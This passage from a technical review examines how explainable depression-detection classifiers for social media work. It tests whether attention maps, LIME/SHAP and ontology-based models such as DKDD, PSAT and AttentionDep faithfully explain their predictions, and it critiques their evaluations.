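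The mapping could still help predict the label, for the same reason as the "One in four" tweet, if the depressed group posts warnings about a "greater risk" more often. The bullying tweet fits this explanation well because it is about a group of students and does not mention the writer's own mood.

Mao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, acknowledge in their later paper that the analysis of depressed users' thinking relied mainly on two case studies. Han and colleagues had planned a large-scale study of users' metaphors.

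### Later work on figurative language

In the invited talk *Metaphorical Cognition and Its Computational Practices*, Mao (2026) still presents metaphor as a core mechanism of thought. The abstract lists mental well-being among the areas where the pipeline can uncover patterns of thinking. It also mentions emerging evidence from brain activity and behaviour but gives no results.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) also addresses the metaphor, sarcasm and subtle cues through which people at risk often express distress, but its method does not need to reduce a metaphor to a pair of concepts. The system passes ambiguous posts to a second stage, where one route polls several large language models and the other uses language models to extract psychological indicators for a conventional classifier.

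*Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) describes metaphor mappings as "psychologically meaningful features". It also criticizes most explainable methods for still relying on attention weights or predefined linguistic features, and often ignoring how a person's state changes over time. The criticism about change over time could also apply to an encoder that gives the same result when tweets are shuffled.

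A model that recognises a metaphor may also still misjudge its seriousness. *FigSIM* (2026) is a dataset of memes about suicide, labelled for figurative language and severity. Models underestimated severity more often when a meme contained figurative language. In one case, a model correctly identified the figurative devices but classified the meme as suicidal ideation, whereas human annotators had labelled it as suicide planning.

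## Tests of whether attention weights explain a prediction

Maps of red tweets and ranked metaphors explain a prediction only if the model relied on the items with high attention weights. In the 2020 review for psychiatric researchers, Sheu called the attention mechanism "an indicator of importance". By then, language-processing researchers had been arguing for more than a year about whether attention weights show importance. Their experiments used film reviews, news and hospital records, but the networks closely resembled MDHAN.

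### Different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with an attention layer and compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, or how much the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly. The other was leave-one-out, or how much the output changed when the model was rerun without the word.

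Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau to compare how attention, gradients and leave-one-out rank words. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On film reviews, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on roughly two thirds of the pairs. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, which is close to chance. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about a model, and they accept that unimportant words may add noise to tau. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

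Jain and Wallace then kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw the second set of weights would explain the same prediction differently. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

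One exception was the task of identifying diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are nearly conclusive, so the model has to give them weight. Anchor posts may have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues left them in the data, their model gave more weight to words such as "diagnosed" and "depression". Attention maps may therefore be most reliable when the data reveal the label, but clinicians have the least use for them in those cases.

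In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the layer that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so there might be no single trained model that would produce them all. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

To make the test fairer, they trained a second model to match the first one's outputs while giving different weights, and succeeded. On film reviews, the second model had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Such weights existed, but were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

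Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the original weights were any better than the alternatives. They gave both sets to a simpler model that looks at each word without its neighbours, and measured its F1:

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
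| Weights from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. On a fourth dataset, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well, but they had stayed closer to the original ones. These results are evidence that the weights are useful, which is weaker than evidence that they show why the model labelled a particular text as it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

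Two of their checks would be easy to run on a depression classifier. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second retrains the same model from different random starting points, which produced quite different weights for patients without diabetes. If a depression classifier behaved like that, a different one of the user's tweets could be shaded darkest red each time the developers retrained it, even if the user's label stayed the same.

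### Removing what the model weights most

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran the experiments closest to MDHAN's design. They trained hierarchical attention networks to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings. They then set the highest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

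Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually had the larger effect, but it changed the model's decision in only 9 to 14% of documents across four datasets. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each indicate its topic. Still, these documents typically had ten sentences or fewer, and Serrano and Smith found the result surprising.

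They then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. If attention ranks items well, this should take few removals. Ranking by gradients often took fewer. In every model whose encoder mixed information between neighbouring items, the documents where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

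In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace saw the same pattern when they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, with tau on film reviews rising from 0.37 to about 0.65. Both results support Han and colleagues' decision to encode each tweet separately, but only indirectly, because neither 2019 study tested a network like theirs.

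### The erasure test on a user's posts

Serrano and Smith intervened inside the network. In a recurrent model such as MDHAN, zeroing a tweet's weight leaves traces of it in the vectors of the tweets around it. To find out whether the model needed the tweet at all, researchers have to delete it from the input:

1. Run the classifier on the user's full history and record the probability of depression.
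2. Delete the ten posts with the highest weights and run the whole classifier again.
3. Put them back, delete ten random posts instead, and rerun. Repeat this many times and average the results.
4. Compare the two drops, and do the same for many users.

It also helps to run the reverse test, keeping only the ten highest-weighted posts and comparing them with ten random ones. The table shows invented results for two users with 200 posts each:

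| Posts given to the classifier | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All except the ten highest-weighted | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| All except ten random posts (average) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Only the ten highest-weighted | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Only ten random posts (average) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For user A, deleting the posts highlighted by attention lowers the predicted probability by 0.45, while deleting random posts lowers it by 0.02. The highlighted posts alone also nearly reproduce the original output, so the attention map is faithful for this user.

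For user B, deleting the ten highlighted posts makes almost no difference to the prediction, and those ten alone produce no higher a probability than ten random posts. If the deletion had little effect only because B wrote forty similar posts, the highlighted ten should still produce a high probability by themselves. B's attention map therefore doesn't show what the prediction depends on, though it might look as convincing as A's.

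The random deletions matter because any deletion can disturb a model. Zogan and colleagues excluded users with fewer than ten posts, so MDHAN's output for a user with three would be hard to interpret. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a 2026 article on drug discovery, warns that the result of such a test can depend on what researchers put in place of the deleted material, and says they should report their choice.

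For both Twitter classifiers, researchers would also have to decide how to handle the other input. Deleting a tweet from MDHAN's text branch changes the user's tweet count and perhaps the symptom counts. Holding those features fixed would isolate the effect of the tweets, while recalculating them would show what the model would predict if the person had never posted the tweet. In Han and colleagues' model, a deleted tweet can still affect the prediction through its metaphors unless researchers delete those too.

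### Attention in transformers

Most newer classifiers use transformers such as BERT, which repeatedly compute attention weights between the words in a text. The standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention "heads" each, so it produces 144 sets of weights for one text. Anyone who draws a single attention map has to choose among these sets or combine them.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) compared raw attention with random rankings by deleting the top-ranked items and measuring the drop in the model's output, a metric called comprehensiveness. In older attention networks, the drop averaged 0.248 for attention and 0.060 for random rankings. In transformers, the averages were 0.136 and 0.028. Raw attention was clearly better than chance in both, but a method that combined attention with gradients reached 0.359 in the older networks.

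Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats raw attention as a starting point. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention maps as useful for generating hypotheses that researchers then need to test by disabling parts of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the objection that different attention weights can give nearly the same output, and lists two methods that have become standard alternatives. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers, accounting for information that passes through a layer unchanged. Relevance propagation starts from the output and distributes the score backwards through the whole network, including the parts without attention.

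Attention can still be useful as part of an explanation method. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) tested six explanation methods on six combinations of clinical model and task. Chefer, which combines attention with gradients, was the most faithful. It beat the runner-up, Integrated Gradients, in four combinations and each of the other four methods in at least five. LIME and SHAP did worse than the gradient-based methods.

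That ranking may not hold for text about depression, but it is a reason not to assume that replacing an attention map with SHAP solves the problem. SHAP is the most common choice in clinical work on depression. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models for Clinical Depression* (2025) found that it was the main explanatory tool in 70% of studies.

Some researchers who defend raw attention also test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention offers one explanation among several. It then deletes the sentences with the highest weights from legal cases and checks whether the predictions change.

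### What depression researchers have tested

Neither Zogan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues ran a test like this. They show attention maps for selected users and remove whole components of the model to see whether F1 falls. Removing a component shows whether it improves accuracy, but an accurate model can still have a misleading attention map.

Researchers still use attention maps as explanations. *SleepDepNet* (Kumar, Sangwan and Sharma, 2026) presents a transformer that classifies Reddit posts by sleep quality and depressive sentiment. In the post "I feel hopeless and exhausted after another sleepless night", the model's attention map highlights "hopeless" and "exhausted". Kumar and colleagues say such maps help mental health professionals understand why the model flagged a post.

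Their evidence is a few examples and an ablation. Removing the attention mechanism lowered the combined F1 from 0.88 to 0.84, and removing the sentiment and emotion features lowered it further, to 0.79. A map of highlighted words doesn't show what those features contributed.

Kumar and colleagues first labelled posts using keywords, including "awake all night" and "insomnia" for poor sleep and "refreshed" for good sleep. ChatGPT then reviewed 10,000 of the 50,000 posts, and two people independently labelled a subset. The example maps highlight "Awake all night" and "feeling refreshed". Even if these highlights accurately reflect how the model made its predictions, they could show only that it had learned the keyword list.

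Other studies evaluate explanations without testing faithfulness, even when they use the word. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) measures "faithfulness" by how well a language model's explanation picks out the same passages as expert annotators, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. In an evaluation of *R-GCRED*, a 2026 system that bases its predictions on evidence of symptoms, people preferred its explanations, which include symptoms, rating them 4.46 on average, against 3.68 for SHAP and 3.42 for LIME.

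Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed faithfulness test of a depression classifier in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*. Their system combines four transformers to label posts for eight emotions, such as hopelessness, and four levels of severity. It uses LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a positive or negative weight.

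Islam and colleagues masked the words that LIME ranked highest and scored how far the predicted probability fell:

| Task | Five words masked | Ten words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Severity | 0.11 | 0.21 |

They also compared two ways of removing words. For emotions with ten words, deleting the words gave 0.28 and replacing them with an "unknown" marker gave 0.23, so the choice mattered somewhat. Because LIME relies on random sampling, they ran it five times on each post. The top-ten lists overlapped by 0.66 for emotions, so two runs typically shared about eight of their ten words.

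These results are better evidence than a collection of maps, but they lack a comparison with masking random words. Ten words is half of a twenty-word post, so masking any ten might lower the probability noticeably. Some drop is also expected because LIME picks words by altering the text and recording the effect on the prediction.

When Islam and colleagues masked explicit phrases such as "I'm worthless", the predicted probability fell steeply. It fell much less when they masked indirect ones such as "I'm tired of trying". Word-level explanations may therefore work worst for people who never describe their distress directly, the group that Han and colleagues hoped to reach by analysing metaphors.

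Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, explain a classifier of Reddit posts with SHAP and by displaying the attention weights on links between related posts. They say these explanations align with established psycholinguistic theories of depression. Such agreement makes the explanations more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to how the classifier makes its predictions. The labels come from the Reddit communities where people posted, so even a faithful explanation might highlight little more than signs of which forum a post came from.

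## Clinical knowledge inside the model: DKDD, PSAT and AttentionDep

When an attention map marks the word "awake", the reader has to make the connection to insomnia. Knowledge-aware methods build that connection into the classifier by feeding it clinical concepts from an ontology or a knowledge graph. *Deep Knowledge-infusion for Explainable Depression Detection* (2024) describes one such classifier and justifies the approach by arguing that explanations from LIME and SHAP suit developers but are of limited use to end users, who need concepts that a clinician understands.

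This kind of explanation can include insomnia even if the word never appears in the post. That makes it closer to a description of symptoms, but the concept may still not apply to the writer.

### Four posts about insomnia

An ontology lists the concepts in a field, sorts them into classes and states how they relate to each other. A knowledge graph is a network of concepts joined by labelled relations. Researchers usually store it as triplets, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them. A very small ontology for depression might contain these:

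| Concept | Relation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | is a | symptom of depression |
| Divorce | is a | life event linked to depression |
| Psychotherapy | is a | treatment for depression |

A knowledge graph could hold the same triplets and add others, such as "insomnia causes fatigue".

A program then has to match posts to concepts. The simplest way is to look words up in a list, but *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) points out that "depression" can also mean an economic slump or a tropical storm, and that people often express depression implicitly. Comparing word vectors finds more matches, because the vectors for "can't drop off" and "insomnia" may be close.

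Even perfect matching leaves a problem. Here are four invented posts:

- Insomnia again, fourth night this week.
- No insomnia since I changed shifts.
- My sister's insomnia is wearing us all out.
- I had awful insomnia in 2014.

All four posts are about insomnia, so a good matching program should link them to that concept. Only the post about the fourth night reports a symptom the writer has now. The triplet "insomnia is a symptom of depression" is true in all four cases because it describes the illness, not the person.

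### DKDD and its critical factors

*Depression Detection Using Digital Traces on Social Media* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents DKDD (Deep Knowledge-Aware Depression Detection), which looks for social media users at risk of depression and lists the factors behind each detection. According to Iowa State University's news article about the work, *Detecting depression using digital traces on social media*, DKDD was trained on more than 1.3 million archived Reddit posts and 2,500 entries from the health website WebMD.

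*LMILAtt* (2025), a later paper on depression detection, summarises DKDD as recognising clinically significant terms in a user's posts, aligning them with a medical ontology and extracting features of their distribution over time. The ontology is the same for every user, but a mechanism called ontology attention captures how closely each user's posts resemble each factor in it, and the model uses these similarities in its prediction. DKDD can weight a factor such as hopelessness or divorce, whereas MDHAN weights tweets.

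Wenli Zhang, who led the work, contrasts this with classifiers that look for positive or negative sentiment. People complain about bad films and bad weather without being depressed, so a medical term should be a more specific sign than a complaint. But all four posts about insomnia contain the medical term. Tracking terms over time may help separate a single mention from weeks of them, although the date of a post can differ from that of the episode it describes. The post about 2014 would count as a mention on the day it was posted.

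Zhang and colleagues wanted a mechanism that uses expert-verified factors and raises the F1 score, and they report that domain knowledge "greatly improves performance". A system could do both and still list factors that don't apply to a particular user. For example, an expert can verify that divorce is a risk factor without knowing whether the user is the one who got divorced.

### Adding up mentions

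*Few-Shot Learning for Mental Disorder Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that three of the same researchers worked on. The system uses an ontology with classes for symptoms, life events and treatments, and its calculation is easy to follow.

The system cuts a user's posts into short windows of text. For each window, it gives the language model Flan-T5 three sentences with a blank to fill. In effect, they ask whether the text is a symptom of depression, a life event linked to it or a treatment for it. Terms from the ontology, such as "dejected mood", "divorce" and the drug name "Abilify", count as positive answers. For a text that begins "I feel so lost after my divorce", the probabilities are 0.60 for a symptom, 0.88 for a life event and 0.0001 for a treatment. The system then adds up the probabilities from all the windows:

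score = (1 / λm) Σᵢ (sᵢ + eᵢ + tᵢ)

Here sᵢ, eᵢ and tᵢ are the three probabilities for window i, m is the number of windows, and λ is a constant the researchers choose.

Unlike attention weights, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so a second week of posts about sleeplessness raises their sum. Liu and colleagues divide the sum by m partly to penalise windows that repeat the same symptom, but this penalises unrelated posts just as much. Fourteen windows about sleeplessness add ten times as much to the score of someone with 100 windows as to that of someone with 1,000. A depressed user who also writes a lot about football would therefore get a lower score.

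The method assumes that the more symptoms, life events and treatments someone mentions, the likelier it is that they have or will develop the disorder. Liu and colleagues treat open discussion of treatment as a strong sign. That may well hold on average, but someone whose sister takes Abilify can also mention treatment often. The rule also joins the three classes with "or", so talk of treatment alone can be enough for a positive result. Under the DSM criteria, life events and treatments cannot make up for a missing symptom.

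Liu and colleagues tested the system on Reddit users from eRisk, a series of shared tasks on early detection. The data include 214 users with depression and 1,493 controls. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | F1 for depression |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 alone | 0.529 |
| With vectors adapted to each user | 0.625 |
| With the ontology questions | 0.794 |
| With both | 0.913 |

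The starting figure is a little low, since Flan-T5 reached 0.611 elsewhere in the paper with a trained prompt instead of a handwritten one. The ontology questions still help a great deal, but they introduce both a split into three simpler questions and a clinical vocabulary. Testing the same three questions with unrelated answer words would show how much of the gain comes from the vocabulary.

Another experiment hints at how much the system relies on what people write once they are ill. F1 was between 0.727 and 0.738 with one month of posts from before the onset of depression, and 0.793 with only the last two weeks of posts before the prediction. The later posts gave a better result despite covering about half as much time, perhaps because they contained more symptoms or more talk of diagnosis and treatment.

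Two psychiatrists then read a random selection of text segments and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a person with the disorder had written each one. Their average ratings correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.87, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.96. This is more expert checking than either Twitter classifier received, but the psychiatrists did not rate whether the text showed a symptom. The model gave "I don't have many friends" a score of 0.99 for depression. A psychiatrist could agree that people with depression often write this, yet having few friends is not one of the nine DSM symptoms.

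### PSAT: nine questions inside a transformer

*A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the PHQ-9 instead of a list of risk factors. Its classifier, PSAT (ProcesS knowledge-infused cross ATtention), has nine blocks, one for each PHQ-9 question. The explanation shows which words in a post the model connected with each question.

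To build the ontology, they took the PHQ-9 word list from *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* and added codes from SNOMED-CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. Each entry has a question, a phrase and a code, as in their example "Q1, loss of pleasure, 404684003". They argue that such codes let clinicians trace an explanation to a source they understand. In SNOMED-CT, though, 404684003 is the code for "clinical finding", a top-level category that covers symptoms and diseases in general, so a clinician who looked it up would learn nothing about loss of pleasure.

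They then expanded the list with phrases that keyword programs had extracted from Reddit posts, keeping the 4,700 of about 18,000 that also appear in SNOMED-CT. They added a phrase to a question if the cosine similarity between their vectors was at least 0.80, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Cosine similarity handles negation poorly, because "sleeping well" and "sleeping badly" occur in much the same contexts and can have similar vectors. The phrases came from all the posts in three of the evaluation datasets, so the ontology contains vocabulary from the test posts.

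PSAT connects the post with the questions through cross-attention. In BERT, each word draws information from the rest of the text. In cross-attention, it draws information from somewhere else, here from the PHQ-9 concepts. For question number k:

Zₖ = softmax(Q Kₖᵀ / √d) Vₖ

Q contains a query vector for each word of the post. Kₖ and Vₖ contain a key vector and a value vector for each concept belonging to question k, and d is the length of the vectors. PSAT computes the weights by comparing queries with keys, as Han and colleagues' classifier does, but applies them to separate value vectors. (The formula printed in the paper has V inside the softmax; the one given here is the standard form.) PSAT then joins the nine results and computes its prediction from them.

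Take the word "awake" and two of the nine blocks, with invented scores and two concepts in each block:

| Block | Concept | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Insomnia | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Sleep | Sleeping too much | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Appetite | Poor appetite | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Appetite | Overeating | 0.0 | 0.48 |

Each word's attention weights sum to one in every block, even when the word has nothing to do with the block's subject, as with "awake" in the appetite block. Every block therefore produces an output for every post, including posts that never mention its subject. The weights alone can't show which of the nine questions contributed most to a prediction, although Dalal and colleagues write that the attention matrices reveal this. The contribution also depends on the value vectors and the final layer.

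### Is the guideline causal?

Dalal and colleagues claim that the guideline is "causal in the reasoning process". This is true by design in a narrow sense. The concept vectors lie on the path from the post to the prediction, so changing them can change the output. Explanations added to a finished model don't have this property, which is why Dalal and colleagues wanted an alternative.

However, the vectors could matter for reasons unrelated to their clinical meaning. Nine extra blocks give the network many more numbers to adjust in training, and it might use the sleep block to detect long posts or mentions of university. The paper also describes the blocks in two ways. In the prose, the keys and values come from the nine questions, but in the pseudocode they come from the post's own phrases after matching with the ontology. Every block in the pseudocode receives the same phrases, so only a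 separate embedding layer distinguishes the sleep block from the appetite block.

Two experiments would test the claim. Researchers could retrain PSAT with nine questions from a car insurance form in place of the PHQ-9. If F1 stayed the same, any improvement would come from the extra blocks and not from the guideline. They could also remove the sleep concepts from the trained model. If this lowered the predicted probability by 0.20 for posts about sleeplessness and by 0.02 for other posts, the sleep block would be responding to sleep problems, as its label suggests. A drop of 0.08 for both would suggest that the block isn't specific to sleep.

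The main results instead compare PSAT with other models. One dataset is a version of eRisk with 79 users who reported clinical depression and 749 controls. PRIMATE is a set of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for help with depression, on which models predict a yes or no for each PHQ-9 question. Six mental health professionals in Bangalore annotated both. These are some of the F1 scores, in per cent:

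| Model | eRisk | PRIMATE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| MentalBERT | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| ClinicalT5 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| MentalBART | 58.2 | 54.4 |
| MentaLLAMA | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| PSAT | 59.3 | 61.6 |

PSAT scores highest on both datasets, by 1.1 points on eRisk and 5.2 on PRIMATE. The other models lack the guideline, but they also differ from PSAT in size, design and training text, so the comparison can't isolate what the guideline adds. Dalal and colleagues also tested PSAT on a dataset about suicide risk, replacing the nine blocks with five based on another clinical scale. Its accuracy there was 72.1%, below MentaLLAMA's 73.3%.

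The PRIMATE result comes closest to a test of symptoms, because experts labelled each post question by question. PSAT's precision on it was 63.7%, so roughly one in three of its positive answers was wrong. Even a correct "yes" may not mean the writer has the symptom, because Dalal and colleagues describe the task as finding phrases that can answer the questions. "No insomnia since I changed shifts" answers the question about sleep, even though the writer is denying the symptom.

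PSAT also has an F1 of 1.0 for the category "bias or abuse" in CAMS, a dataset of 5,051 posts labelled by what may have caused the person's depression, such as work or a relationship. A perfect score on any category is surprising because the annotators' agreement across the whole dataset was only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### "Tired of failure"

GPT-3.5 writes PSAT's explanations from the post and the concepts that PSAT's attention picked out. An explanation can therefore describe the post accurately even if PSAT based its prediction on something else.

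In one example, a Reddit user describes taking a break from work for a business idea that failed. The user mentions "poor eating habits" and difficulty sleeping, and writes "I'm really tired of failure". The explanation generated with PSAT's concepts lists poor appetite, trouble falling and staying asleep, and a "feeling of tiredness", which closely follow three items on the PHQ-9. But "tired of failure" means fed up with failing, not fatigued, and "poor eating habits" may mean eating unhealthy food with a normal appetite. The explanation presents both as symptoms, and a clinician who saw only the explanation would have no reason to doubt them.

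Dalal and colleagues present this example as a success because the explanation uses PHQ-9 concepts. The version generated with ClinicalT5's words is closer to the post. It describes the failed business, the emotional strain and the lack of support from family and friends, but it doesn't list symptoms.

Their measure of explanation quality, Average Knowledge Capture (AKC), also rewards this vocabulary. It compares the highlighted words with the concepts in the ontology, and higher scores are supposed to mean a closer match. The printed formula adds up each cosine similarity multiplied by its own logarithm, which doesn't behave that way:

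| Cosine similarity | Similarity × log(similarity) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.23 |
| 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every value between 0 and 1 gives a negative result, and a perfect match gives zero. Reversing the sign would make a mediocre match score higher than a perfect one. The published AKC scores are positive, so the software presumably calculates something else. Even a corrected version would favor PSAT, because its blocks compare every word with these same concepts. It would also give a perfect score for highlighting "insomnia" in the post about the sister.

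Dalal and colleagues compared PSAT's explanations of 15 posts with explanations written by five psychology faculty members. A program that counts types of words scored PSAT's higher on "analytic" language, and the two sets had almost the same AKC (0.350 for PSAT and 0.346 for the faculty). Dalal and colleagues conclude that the content of PSAT's explanations is "at least as good as human explanations". Neither measure checks whether an explanation is correct. Replacing "poor appetite" with "overeating" could reverse an explanation's meaning and leave both scores almost unchanged. Asking the five psychologists to mark errors in PSAT's 15 explanations would have been more informative, and probably less work than writing their own.

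### AttentionDep: word pairs and a graph from Wikipedia

In *AttentionDep*, Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues (2025) object that PSAT is impractical when only a few posts are available, because it needs detailed information from a user to cover all the PHQ-9 symptoms. Their model grades a single Reddit post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression, using background knowledge it looks up for each post instead of a fixed set of questions.

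Three of the five researchers had argued in a survey, *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2024), that knowledge graphs represent clinical relationships explicitly. To build one, the team collected text from 183 Wikipedia pages, including "Major depressive disorder", "Telephone phobia" and "Filipino psychology". GPT-4o-mini turned 10,559 sentences into 41,676 triplets. The team combined these with an existing collection drawn from Wikipedia and kept the triplets that had at least one concept very similar to an entry on their list of topics and that a language model judged valid. Human annotators then merged different wordings of the same relation, such as "causes" and "cause_to". The final graph has 6,371 triplets.

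They call this knowledge "clinically validated", but the validation they describe consists of a similarity threshold and a language model's yes-or-no answer, so the term is an overstatement. That may not matter much for a general statement such as "insomnia causes fatigue", which a careful reader of Wikipedia would usually get right.

AttentionDep processes the words of a post with a recurrent network and an attention layer, then combines each pair of neighbours:

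bⱼ = GELU(W [hⱼ ; hⱼ₊₁] + c)

The model joins the vectors of words j and j+1 and passes them through a small layer with learned parameters W and c. GELU is a smooth function that passes on large positive values and suppresses negative ones. Ibrahimov and colleagues give the example of "pretending" and "happy", which are neutral or positive separately but sound bleak together. Pairs should also help with simple negation, because "no insomnia" gets its own vector.

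For each post, the model retrieves the most similar Wikipedia sentences, forms a small graph from their triplets and computes a vector for each concept in it. Cross-attention is then supposed to strengthen the word pairs that are relevant to these concepts. The printed formula can't work, because it takes the queries and values from the word pairs but the keys from the concepts. If a post has 20 pairs and its graph has 50 concepts, each pair gets 50 weights, but there are only 20 value vectors to multiply them by. (PSAT avoids this by taking keys and values from the same source.) The program must do something different from the formula, and a reader needs to know what it does to interpret a highlighted pair.

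### Severity levels and the 5-point gain

Severity levels have an order, so calling a moderate post "minimal" is a worse mistake than calling it "mild". Ibrahimov and colleagues build this into the training targets. Instead of giving the correct level a target of 1 and the others 0, they make the target for each level proportional to exp(−β × distance), where distance is the number of steps from the correct level. For a moderate post, the targets are:

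| | Minimal | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| β = 4.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With β = 1, the neighbouring levels get a substantial share. The paper lists a "severity scale" of 4.5, which appears to be β. At that value, the targets are nearly the same as ordinary ones. In the researchers' tuning trials, this parameter had no significant effect on the scores.

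AttentionDep's main result is a gain of over 5% in graded F1 compared with the best baseline. In graded F1, an exactly correct level counts as a true positive, a level that is too high as a false positive and one that is too low as a false negative. Say a model grades 100 posts and gets 66 right, 19 too high and 15 too low. Its graded precision is 66/85 = 0.78, its graded recall is 66/81 = 0.81 and its graded F1 is 0.795, which is AttentionDep's score on the four-level dataset (one sentence in the paper has 78.5%, but the table and the conclusion agree on 79.5%). AttentionDep therefore assigned the right level to about 66% of posts, while the best baseline, with a graded F1 of 0.742, got about 59% right. The measure also ignores the size of an error, so calling a severe post "minimal" counts the same as calling it "moderate".

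Results for the "mild" level may be less reliable than the rest. There were fewer than 300 mild posts, and Ibrahimov and colleagues added altered copies (augmentation) to reach 580. If they did this before setting aside the test posts, versions of the same post could appear in both training and testing.

Unlike Dalal and colleagues, they report what happens when they take the clinical knowledge out. These are graded F1 scores, averaged over five runs, for the dataset with four levels and for a version without the mild posts:

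| Version | Four levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.741 | 0.773 |
| Single words and pairs | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| Single words and graph | 0.768 | 0.790 |
| Single words, pairs and graph | 0.795 | 0.805 |
| Best baseline (a plain CNN) | 0.742 | 0.753 |

Adding the graph to the version with pairs raises the score by 0.036 on four levels, about two thirds of the lead over the baseline, and by 0.017 on three levels, about a third of the lead. This is better evidence that the knowledge contributes than a comparison with unrelated models, although a graph about an unrelated subject such as geology would be a useful control here too. The baseline, a plain convolutional network with no clinical knowledge, beat every specialised depression model in the comparison on these two datasets, including the group's own earlier model with a fixed knowledge graph.

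Ibrahimov and colleagues illustrate the model's explanations by highlighting words and word pairs in selected posts. In a moderate post, "abusive relationship" gets more weight than either word alone. In a severe one, "diagnosed anxiety" stands out. Neither pair names a symptom of depression, since an abusive relationship is a life event and anxiety is a different diagnosis. "Diagnosed" is also one of the disclosure words that Han and colleagues removed from their data. To justify reading the weights as importance, Ibrahimov and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as having empirically validated the link, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion was considerably weaker.

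The pairs do have one practical advantage over a bare concept, because they keep some of the surrounding text. If AttentionDep highlighted the pair ending in "insomnia", or the one beginning with it in the post that starts with the word, a reader would see:

| Post | Highlighted pair |
|---|---|
| Insomnia again, fourth night this week | "Insomnia again" |
| No insomnia since I changed shifts | "No insomnia" |
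| My sister's insomnia is wearing us all out | "'s insomnia" |
| I had awful insomnia in 2014 | "awful insomnia" |

AttentionDep keeps the negation but loses "sister", because the standard word splitter in the NLTK toolkit it uses separates "sister" from "'s". It also loses the year, which is two words away from "insomnia", so the episode from 2014 looks like the most severe of the four cases.

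## Matching posts to questionnaire items

PSAT and AttentionDep use clinical concepts while the network processes a post. Scale-guided methods use clinical knowledge earlier, to choose which posts the classifier receives. They compare every post with the items of a depression questionnaire and keep the closest matches. The explanation can then pair a post with a symptom item such as "Changes in Sleeping Pattern", even though the training data has no symptom labels.

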